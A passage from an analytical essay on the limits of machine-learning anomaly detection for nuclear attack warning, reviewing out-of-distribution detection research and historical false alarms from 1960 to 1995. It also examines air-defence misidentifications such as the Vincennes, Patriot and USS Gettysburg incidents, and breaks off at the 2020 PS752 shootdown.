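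Noticing that an input is unfamiliar is a different task from working out what caused it. Suppose a satellite's software records two infrared features every ten minutes: the number of hot spots and their average brightness, on a scale where a standard test missile scores 1. In routine data, the number averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the brightness averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two features vary independently, a simple novelty score is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

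score = √{[(number − 2) / 1]² + [(brightness − 1) / 0.1]²}

| Invented event | Hot spots | Brightness | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine test launches | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Attack with 32 missiles | 32 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Fault that quadruples the brightness | 2 | 4.0 | 30 |
| Fault that displays one plume 32 times | 32 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Attack with two missiles | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |

The large attack and both faults have the same score, while the attack with two missiles is entirely familiar. An engineer who looks at the two features separately can tell the brightness fault from the large attack, but only by knowing that no existing missile motor burns four times as brightly as the standard one, and a new, much larger missile might. The copying fault and the large attack have identical features, so no system could learn to tell them apart from these two numbers alone. The engineer would need further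 evidence, such as whether all 32 plumes follow exactly the same path.

A novelty score measures how improbable the evidence is in routine operation, but the officer needs the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is in an attack with how probable it is in a false alarm. When a new fault causes the false alarm, routine records contain no examples of that fault or of an attack.

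### Why likelihood can mislead

Even the easier task of noticing unfamiliar inputs has proved difficult. An old idea is to train a generative model, which estimates how likely each possible input is, and then reject inputs to which it assigns a low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the training data, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

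The likelihoods are in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. The house numbers scored 2.389 and the new animal and vehicle photographs 3.464. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Other types of generative model had the same problem, and stopping the training earlier did not prevent it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a higher likelihood than house numbers.

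The single most likely input may be quite untypical. *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that familiar samples usually have a lower likelihood than the peak of the distribution, so an unfamiliar input closer to the peak can score higher than all of them. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that this effect is especially strong when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the familiar ones. By analogy, a model might assign a higher likelihood to a smooth, almost blank picture from a failing infrared detector than to a normal view of cloud.

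Researchers are still trying to fix this. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) adds stronger disturbances to inputs that are less similar to stored familiar examples, and finds that this puts the likelihoods back in the expected order. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a model that converts each image into a pattern of noise. Unfamiliar images become patterns that would be very unusual for real noise, which a statistical test can detect even when the images' likelihood is high. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) argues that likelihood itself is sound and that raw pixels cause the problem. Likelihood calculated from the internal features of a network already trained on other images performed about as well as the leading methods.

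### The wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that choosing a different score would not fix the problem. A generative model estimates p(x), the probability density of input x among familiar data. A detector needs p(OOD|x), the probability that x came from a different distribution. That probability depends on the ratio p(x|OOD) / p(x), so p(x) alone does not determine it.

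Li and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate model of the familiar data is centred on 0. Given one random value of each kind, it picks out the unfamiliar one about 86% of the time. A badly wrong model centred far to the left does so about 92% of the time, because it treats the larger value as the unfamiliar one. Someone could choose this worse model on purpose only if they knew that unfamiliar values tend to be larger.

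Many detectors use a classifier instead of a generative model, and reject inputs when the classifier's confidence is low or its internal features are unusual. But a classifier learns only the features that separate its own categories. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on the network's features ranked a cat, truck or aeroplane as more familiar than a dog only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In their tests of 14 larger networks, detectors with confidence thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

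Bayesian methods try to measure a network's uncertainty by varying its internal parameters and checking whether its outputs still agree. Li and colleagues object that this measures uncertainty about which familiar label to choose, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate even though unfamiliar inputs remain possible. Miani is more hopeful about these methods. The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) varies the parameters only in directions that the training data leave undetermined, and reports leading results in detecting unfamiliar inputs with large networks. Miani agrees with Li and colleagues that larger networks and more data reduce the problem without solving it.

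The objection matters even more for attack warning, because a system that calculated p(OOD|x) perfectly would still not establish whether an unfamiliar input came from an attack or a fault.

### Benchmarks and simulated attacks

Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that practical detectors do well on many benchmarks. They suggest that real data may have helpful properties, such as a clear gap, and that benchmarks test average cases, whereas the theorems concern the worst case. This is a fair reply for clouds and broken chips, which do not adapt to the detector, but a weaker one for an enemy who can study the detector and look for the worst case.

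Engineers can also add simulated attacks and faults to the training data, so that these are no longer unfamiliar and the system can learn to classify them. According to *Machine Learning*, methods that assume a form for unfamiliar data succeed only if that form is realistic. Li and colleagues showed this by training a network to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but failed with hamsters and mice, which were more similar to the familiar categories.

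Physics largely determines how bright a missile's plume is and how fast the missile accelerates, so engineers who know the missile can simulate both well. But the number of missiles, their timing and their targets depend on the enemy's plans. A simulated attack therefore includes a guess about enemy doctrine, and a system trained on it will make predictions as if that guess were correct.

Mixing simulated and real data carries a further danger. If every attack in the training data is simulated and every harmless event is real, a network may learn to recognise simulated images, perhaps because they have less noise. It could then classify a real attack as harmless because the images come from a real sensor. It could also classify test data as an attack if they entered the live feed, as they did in 1979. Engineers can reduce this risk by also simulating harmless events and by inserting simulated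 plumes into real recordings, but they have no real attack to check the result against.

A related method trains a network to be uncertain about a varied collection of unfamiliar images. In experiments by Li and colleagues, this improved detection on most benchmarks with new kinds of object, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images. A warning system with the same weakness might become less reliable as its sensors aged.

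### Abstaining when time is short

A learned system can also abstain, passing an input to a person instead of classifying it. It should do so only if abstaining has a lower expected harm than guessing. Suppose an air-defence crew considers firing at an airliner and failing to fire at a missile equally harmful, and assigns each a harm of 1. If p is the probability that a track is a missile, the better guess has an expected harm of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Let c be the expected harm of abstaining, including harm from the time lost and from the chance that the person chooses wrongly. The system should abstain when p is greater than c and less than 1 − c.

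If c is 0.1, the system should refer every track with a probability between 10% and 90%. If c is 0.4, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%, and if c is 0.5 or more, abstaining is never better than guessing. c rises as the missile approaches. If the system abstains after 20 seconds, a crew that had 100 seconds before impact has 80 left. If it abstains after 95, the crew has no time to respond, so abstaining amounts to a decision not to fire.

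In nuclear warning, abstaining is a bigger problem for a country that relies on launch on warning than for one that can wait. For filtering software, the safe default is to pass doubtful tracks to the operators, which adds to their work. Bomatter and colleagues say their method strictly controls how often a detector wrongly rejects familiar inputs. If that rate were 1%, the detector would refer one harmless launch to the operators every five shifts with 20 launches a shift, but three a day during a war with 300 launches a day. Controlling this rate does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector wrongly accepts, because that depends on what those inputs are like.

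A large real attack would also be unfamiliar, so a system that abstained on all unfamiliar inputs would abstain during one. If the system used one of the American duty teams' three minutes before abstaining, the officers would have two left to work out the cause.

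## Nuclear false alarms from 1960 to 1995 and how each was recognised

No duty officer has ever seen a nuclear missile attack, so the people who judged past alarms had the same gap in their experience that a learned system would have in its training data. They still recognised every false alarm on public record before anyone fired. Five cases are documented well enough to examine how they did it. Knowledge of the world mattered less in these cases than the most famous one, the Soviet alarm of 1983, suggests.

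### The rising Moon, 1960

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles to NORAD. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, NORAD went to its highest level of alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an annotated collection of declassified documents, mentions only that officers quickly realised the report was false. The radar had picked up echoes from the Moon, which was rising over Norway.

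A radar measures distance by timing an echo. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. A radar that sends, for example, 25 pulses a second has sent 64 more by then. Unless engineers have allowed for such late echoes, the computer matches the echo to the most recent pulse and calculates that the object is less than 6,000 kilometres away, where a missile might be.

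How the officers recognised the error is less certain than what caused it. In a widely repeated version, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting. The Soviet Union was unlikely to attack North America while its leader was there. Khrushchev really was in New York that week, but the exchange comes from later retellings.

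If the story is true, people used contextual knowledge to recognise the alarm as false. They seem to have used physical knowledge to explain it only afterwards, since in Gulf News' account officials identified the Moon later. A program could have identified the Moon that night by comparing the direction of the echoes with the Moon's position in an almanac, or by changing the interval between pulses, which makes the Moon appear to jump while a nearby object stays in place.

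### Simulated missiles on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The same simulated attack appeared at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The number of missiles gave the officers no reason for doubt, because the simulation represented a large-scale attack. The Soviet duty officer reasoned four years later that a real attack would be massive, and the same reasoning would have made the 1979 alarm more believable.

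NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. According to a declassified paper at the National Security Archive, apparently about this incident, the first doubts arose in under sixty seconds. SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed data, and their officers noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute.

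Sources give different times for the end of the alarm. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight to declare itself confident that there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American non-profit group, puts the decisive moment at six minutes, when satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles. The two times may refer to different moments in the same sequence.

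The political climate may also have helped officers recognise the false alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some early scepticism to low tension between Washington and Moscow, and adds that NORAD checked with the radar sites, which were not detecting an attack. But according to the National Security Archive, relations had already worsened over the previous year. NORAD's briefers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the outset they had thought the warning was very likely false. They had a motive to say so, since Hart was asking why nobody had told the president. The sensor data, which showed no attack, are much better evidence of how the officers knew.

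Software for testing NORAD's new computers somehow passed a simulated attack to the regular display. The first press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, a story that still circulates but that the National Security Archive calls a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

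NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test centre for 16 million dollars, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Before the centre opened, one simulated target in a March 1980 radar test was also mistaken for a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). NORAD convened a conference about a minute after the test tape started.

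### Random twos, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, describes the night of 3 June. The display at SAC showed 2 missiles, and soon 200. In less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes the display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon was undamaged, so anyone there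 could tell that something was wrong.

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated, and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. No satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's screen never showed the false missiles, because its data came by another route. When SAC telephoned, NORAD's staff could therefore answer immediately that they had no sign of a launch.

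The alert still took 33 minutes to end, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Procedures caused part of the delay. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. A conference at that level automatically triggered other precautions, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

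NORAD then installed a program to detect any recurrence of the error. The error recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the program missed it. SAC's crews started their engines a second time and stood down after 17 minutes. A simple rule may fail to catch an error even if the error looks simple in hindsight.

The later remedies were more thorough. NORAD stopped using the attack format for line checks and gave its staff a display of what they were sending to others. It also added check codes, numbers that the sender calculates from a message and the receiver recalculates on arrival. These expose a changed digit only if the sender calculates them before the data reach the faulty part. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Still, testimony in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack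 Assessment System* recorded in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

Accounts differ on how dangerous these false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented anything irrevocable. GAO writes that the false messages nearly caused an international crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, objects that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for faults in the design of the whole system. He also argues that the outcome could have been worse if there had been a Soviet missile test at the same moment or a serious political crisis.

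Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after the officers had identified the data as false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. The 1979 and 1980 cases offer no evidence on whether a real attack would have been missed, because no missiles were coming.

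### Sunlight on high cloud, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker near Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. The computers there processed data from Oko, the Soviet Union's new system of infrared warning satellites, and reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, writes that the system rated the first report as highly reliable.

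Investigators later traced the alarm to an unusual alignment of a satellite, the Sun and high cloud over North Dakota, where the United States had missile silos. The explanation goes in steps:

1. The satellite followed a Molniya orbit, a long ellipse that carried it to about 40,000 kilometres above the northern hemisphere. A satellite moves slowly near the top of such an orbit, so it can watch one region for hours.
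2. From there it viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, close to the visible edge of the Earth. Soviet designers wanted a climbing missile to appear against black space, where its plume would be easy to see, and not against bright ground or cloud.
3. Midnight in Moscow was afternoon in North Dakota. The Sun was in the southern half of the sky there, roughly opposite the satellite, which was to the north.
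4. Sunlight struck the cloud tops at a slant and scattered forwards and upwards, towards the satellite. Drivers get the same kind of glare from a wet road when the Sun is low ahead of them. Water vapour absorbs much of the infrared light at some of the wavelengths where plumes are bright, but high clouds lie above most of the vapour, so more of their glare escapes into space.
5. The detector therefore recorded bright infrared spots near the edge of the Earth, where it would expect plumes. The software classified them as launches.

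The alignment could not last, because the satellite was moving and the Earth was turning. Engineers later dealt with the problem by checking these satellites against one in geostationary orbit, which stays above the same point on the equator. A second sensor of the same type was enough because it views the clouds from another direction, so the same glare is unlikely to reach both.

Nobody in the bunker is known to have worked any of this out that night. As with the false alarm caused by the Moon in 1960, knowledge of physics explained the error afterwards. Petrov doubted the alarm for other reasons, and his account of them raises some problems.

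### How much depended on Petrov

Petrov's main reason was contextual. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, so a report of only five made no sense to him. How far such a clue should lower the estimated odds of a real attack depends on guesses about enemy plans, as the worked example showed. He also had a historical reason, which was that the satellite system was new and he did not trust it. In later interviews he added that the report had passed about thirty layers of automatic checks suspiciously fast.

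The remaining reason, mentioned in Physics Today and many other accounts, is that ground radar showed nothing unusual. This is harder to accept, because radar cannot detect missiles from North Dakota until they rise above the horizon, which takes at least ten minutes in Blair's timetable for missiles flying the other way. In most retellings, Petrov decided after about five minutes, when the radar screens would have been empty even in a real attack. The empty screens became evidence of a false alarm only later, and Petrov recalled that some 23 minutes passed before he knew that nothing had happened. In 2013 he said that he had never been sure the alarm was false.

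Accounts also differ on what Petrov did. In Korducki's version he telephoned his commanders and reported a false alarm, while in others he held the warning back and waited for confirmation that never came. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces and first made the story public in the 1990s, said he was the first to hear Petrov's report.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom Korducki interviewed, says Petrov could not have held anything back, because launch alerts went automatically to the air defence forces, the general staff and the national leaders. Petrov monitored data several levels below anyone who could order a launch. The leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only allowed the system to transmit a launch order. They would then have needed direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding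 to fire. False alarms were also fairly common, and there were procedures for checking them. Podvig concludes that nobody would have launched anything on the basis of that report, though he admires Petrov's courage in contradicting a computer system that the Soviet state was proud of.

Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar argument in 2006, stating that no decision to use nuclear weapons could rest on a single source. Blair disagreed because he believed that leaders who heard of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to respond would have decided to retaliate.

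Podvig seems to be right about Petrov's position, and the popular claim that one man's decision prevented a nuclear war goes well beyond the evidence. It is less clear whether the leaders would have waited for explosions. Podvig describes how the process was supposed to work, but part of the danger in a false alarm is that frightened people will depart from it. Petrov himself said that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported a launch if they had been on shift. If so, the first human check depended on who was on duty, and the system's safety depended on the levels above.

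Officials at those levels had their own reasons to believe in an attack. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. By 1983 he led the country. The Archive's documents record that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a Western first strike that year, to varying degrees. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks before the alarm. A secret American review of 1990, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger".

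What Petrov knew of American war plans made five missiles look like an error, but the political situation that night made an attack look more likely than usual. He gave more weight to the war plans. A better-informed officer, or a language model given every newspaper from that September, might have given more weight to the political situation.

Even the clue about war plans was less reliable than it looks in hindsight. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders worried about a "decapitating" strike on the political leadership and control systems, and built a semi-automatic launch system called Perimeter largely in response. Such a strike might need far fewer missiles than an attack on every silo.

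### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the aurora. A Russian radar near Murmansk detected an object climbing much like a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry. This time the small number of missiles did not reassure anyone, because Russian planners thought a major attack might begin with a single warhead exploded at high altitude to blind the radars.

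The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase that would let him authorise a launch. Officers tracked the rocket by radar and saw that it was heading away from Russia. Accounts often place this about eight minutes after the alarm began. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

The direction of the track, a physical fact, therefore settled the matter. A contextual fact could have settled it before the launch, since Norway had told the Russian government about the rocket weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. A learned system in the same radar station would also have lacked the notice, however much it knew about aurora research.

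There is less evidence about the 1995 alarm than about the American cases because Russia has not published an inquiry. Yeltsin announced the day after the alarm that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some Russian commentators suspected him of exaggerating to distract from the war in Chechnya.

American officers had met similar problems with real objects. Hart and Goldwater list an alarm from October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported an old rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and one of them briefly seemed as if it might land in the United States. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes another false report of a missile off Oregon. William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's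 national security adviser, wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain, which would have been too little time to follow a track for eight minutes.

### Gaps in the record

Far more alarms occurred than anyone has written about. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, and the public record describes only a handful of them. Officers could dismiss many alarms through routine checks. According to a background note at the National Security Archive, they usually recognised Soviet test launches quickly because the tracks pointed in a harmless direction. The famous cases are those in which routine checks were slow or people took visible precautions, so alarms probably called for unusual judgement less often than these cases suggest.

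Accounts of the false alarms sometimes conflict, even in official documents. GAO lists 6 June 1980 among the higher-level conferences, but Hart and Goldwater omit it, and a White House note from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that the alarm stayed below that level. For 1979, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews were on the highest alert, while Gulf News, citing *The New York Times*, reports that missile bases were on a low-level alert.

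Retelling has changed the stories further, and the most quoted scene in the American history of false alarms may combine two different nights. Robert Gates, a later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 favours Kimball's date, because the faulty chip produced numbers of that kind and the 1979 screens showed 1,400. However, the chip could not have produced the figure of 250.

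A more basic limit is that no false alarm on record has led to a launch, and if one had, the records might not have survived. By the earlier formula for systems without a recorded failure, five correct judgements out of five are compatible with people getting up to 45% of such cases wrong. The cases also include no real attack, so they cannot show whether the officers who rejected false warnings would have believed real ones.

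### Origins and clues

The table lists what exposed each error and what else might have exposed it. A consistency rule here is a written condition that compares pieces of data with each other or with a fixed fact.

| Case | Origin of the error | What exposed it | Would a second sensor have caught it? | Would a consistency rule? | Would a narrow classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Misread natural phenomenon | Uncertain; contextual knowledge in later retellings | Yes, but no infrared warning satellites were in service | Yes, by checking the Moon's position | Only with lunar echoes in its training data |
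| Test data, 1979 | False data in the live feed | Direct data from satellites and radars | Yes, and it did | Yes, by comparing the display with the direct data | Probably not, because the data imitated an attack |
| Chip, 1980 | Fault in communications equipment | Direct sensor data and contradictory displays | Yes, and it did | Yes, though the first attempt failed | No, because the error arose after the sensor data |
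| Sunlit cloud, 1983 | Misread natural phenomenon | Contextual knowledge of war plans; historical knowledge of the satellites | Yes, radar after some minutes or a satellite elsewhere | Partly, by flagging times when glare is likely | Possibly, with enough examples of glare |
| Research rocket, 1995 | Harmless launch taken for a threat | Physical knowledge, applied to the track | No, because the rocket was real | Yes, by projecting the track or checking announced launches | Doubtful, because the rocket resembled a Trident |

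Resolving the alarms of 1979 and 1980 took very little broad knowledge. Officers compared a processed display with the sensor data behind it, and a short program could do the same as long as the raw data still arrived by a separate route. In 1995 the officers mainly had to follow the track, and software can project a track faster than people can. Of the five alarms, 1983 is the only well-attested case in which someone rejected the alarm chiefly because of world knowledge, and the testimony for it is mostly his own. The alarm of 1960 may be another, if Slemon really asked the question attributed to him.

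The rules in the table could also cause a system to dismiss a real attack. These cases cannot be used to measure that risk because they were all false alarms. A program that discounted infrared spots over North Dakota whenever the Sun and the satellite lined up would have rejected the false alarm of 1983, but it would also have discounted a real launch from the same silos on the same afternoon.

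## Misread contacts and false reports in air defence and recent operations

People caught the nuclear false alarms before anyone fired, but crews of ships and air-defence batteries have sometimes fired and discovered the error minutes later. Inquiries into these cases offer a test of the common claim that a person who knows the situation will correct a machine's mistakes. In the best-documented case, the machine's output was correct and the crew did not use it.

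### A climbing airliner and a report of a diving fighter

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing about 290 people. At the time the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He could compare the crew's memories with tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, which had recorded the airliner's movements and every button the operators pressed. The first public statement had repeated much of the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times later compared that statement with Fogarty's findings in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

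| | Ship's recordings | Crew's version | First public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving |
| Speed | About 700 km/h | About 820 km/h | More than 800 km/h |
| Path | Inside the civil air corridor | Turning into an attack position | Outside the corridor |
| Identification code | Civil | Military, as used by Iranian F-14 fighters | |

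The ship detected the airliner 87 kilometres away, as it took off from a runway that Iranian fighters also used. Standing guidance told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until it was cleared. The crew then relabelled the airliner an F-14 because of a mistake with the equipment that asks aircraft to identify themselves. This equipment receives replies from a set distance, which the operator has to adjust by hand. He selected the airliner's symbol at take-off and left the distance unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still receiving replies from the airport after the airliner had left. A military code appeared once against the airliner. Fogarty thought it could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, with that day's atmospheric conditions carrying the signal unusually far.

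Nobody has fully explained why, in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, an officer reported that the aircraft was descending while his own console showed it climbing. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the officer read out distances and his listeners took them for heights. The large screens could not show height. The captain's air-defence adviser had the height on a small console in front of him but did not look. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", which is close to the opposite of automation bias.

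The captain, Will Rogers, and his adviser gave about twenty reasons for treating the contact as hostile. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend, and an Iranian patrol aircraft was in a good position to guide one. The contact ignored repeated radio warnings. It had taken off 27 minutes behind any flight on the timetable, and it was about six kilometres from the centre of the corridor, where airliners normally flew. Apart from the military code, the descent and the supposed turn, most of the reasons were accurate contextual knowledge, but they supported the wrong conclusion.

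Other context suggested that the contact was an airliner. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf region each week, and Iranian aircraft had last made a confirmed attack on a ship on 2 February, over 20,000 flights earlier. These figures understate the danger on the day, because Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle in April and another battle was now under way. An officer on the Vincennes stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

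Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the findings that a civil transponder code and a position in the air corridor prove little, because an attacker could use both as camouflage. This is a fair point, but if a crew discounts every sign an enemy could fake, an airliner can show it is harmless only by answering the radio or turning away, and this pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency.

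The frigate USS Sides, about 30 kilometres away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of the ship's operators took it for an Iranian pilgrim flight and say they told an officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain judged the aircraft harmless because of its path, its radar silence, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Some of those reasons would apply even to a real F-14, so he may have reached the right decision without identifying the airliner. He also had an easier task, because the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not in a gun battle.

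Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after he first heard of a possible threat. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent influenced him. Crowe thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, while General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's system alone. A program could have found the contradiction without any world knowledge by comparing the spoken height with the recorded one.

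### Friendly aircraft taken for missiles

In three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the first error came from Patriot, an American air-defence system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how Patriot batteries performed in the invasion. They were there to stop ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. In two incidents, Patriot fired at coalition aircraft after classifying one as an attacking anti-radiation missile and the other as an attacking ballistic missile, killing three aircrew. In the third, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which led the pilot to mistake the battery for an enemy missile site and bomb its radar.

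The full report is secret, and the public summary does not set out the classification rules. Such rules must rely heavily on how an object moves, because a radar echo does not show nationality. A jet returning to base and descending quickly towards a battery can move much like a missile aimed at the radar. An encrypted identification system should have identified the aircraft as friendly, but the Board found that it performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

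The chance to intervene adds little when operators see only the software's conclusions, and Patriot operators had little else with which to contradict the label on the screen. Other American systems were tracking the same airspace, but the links needed to combine their tracks with Patriot's were missing or weak. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was poor. The Board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

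Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in the 30 days of the campaign it engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The Board estimated that the 60 or so batteries in the field had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, the two mistaken engagements amount to one per million observations, which would be an excellent result in a test. Yet of the eleven engagements of incoming missiles or aircraft that the summary describes, those two, almost one in five, were against the coalition's own side. The share was this high despite the low error rate because enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly aircraft, the same base-rate problem that arises with nuclear attack.

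The Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, and SpaceNews read the Board's summary as saying that the batteries had been too autonomous. This remedy seems incomplete, because the crew of the Vincennes had plenty of control. The Board also recommended working identification equipment and a shared picture of the sky, which would give an operator something to check a contact against.

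The same kind of mistake happened over the Red Sea in December 2024. Within about a minute, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters, hitting one. It also targeted a third fighter but did not fire. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* takes these details from the Navy's investigation. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, whose crew was ready to eject.

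The first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer elsewhere in the group of ships. He noticed that a contact others were treating as an incoming anti-ship missile had "blue tracks", the usual colour for friendly forces. Somebody then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The correct identification was on a display before the missiles had done all the damage they could, but the person who noticed it was not the one deciding whether to fire. The crew made the same error as in 2003, although they had a richer network around them than crews had then.

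### A radar turned by 107 degrees

Flight PS752, a Ukrainian airliner, left Tehran on the morning of 8 January 2020. The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing* reports that Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American soldiers in Iraq that night in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Suleimani, and that Iranian troops were expecting a counter-strike. Two Iranian missiles struck the airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

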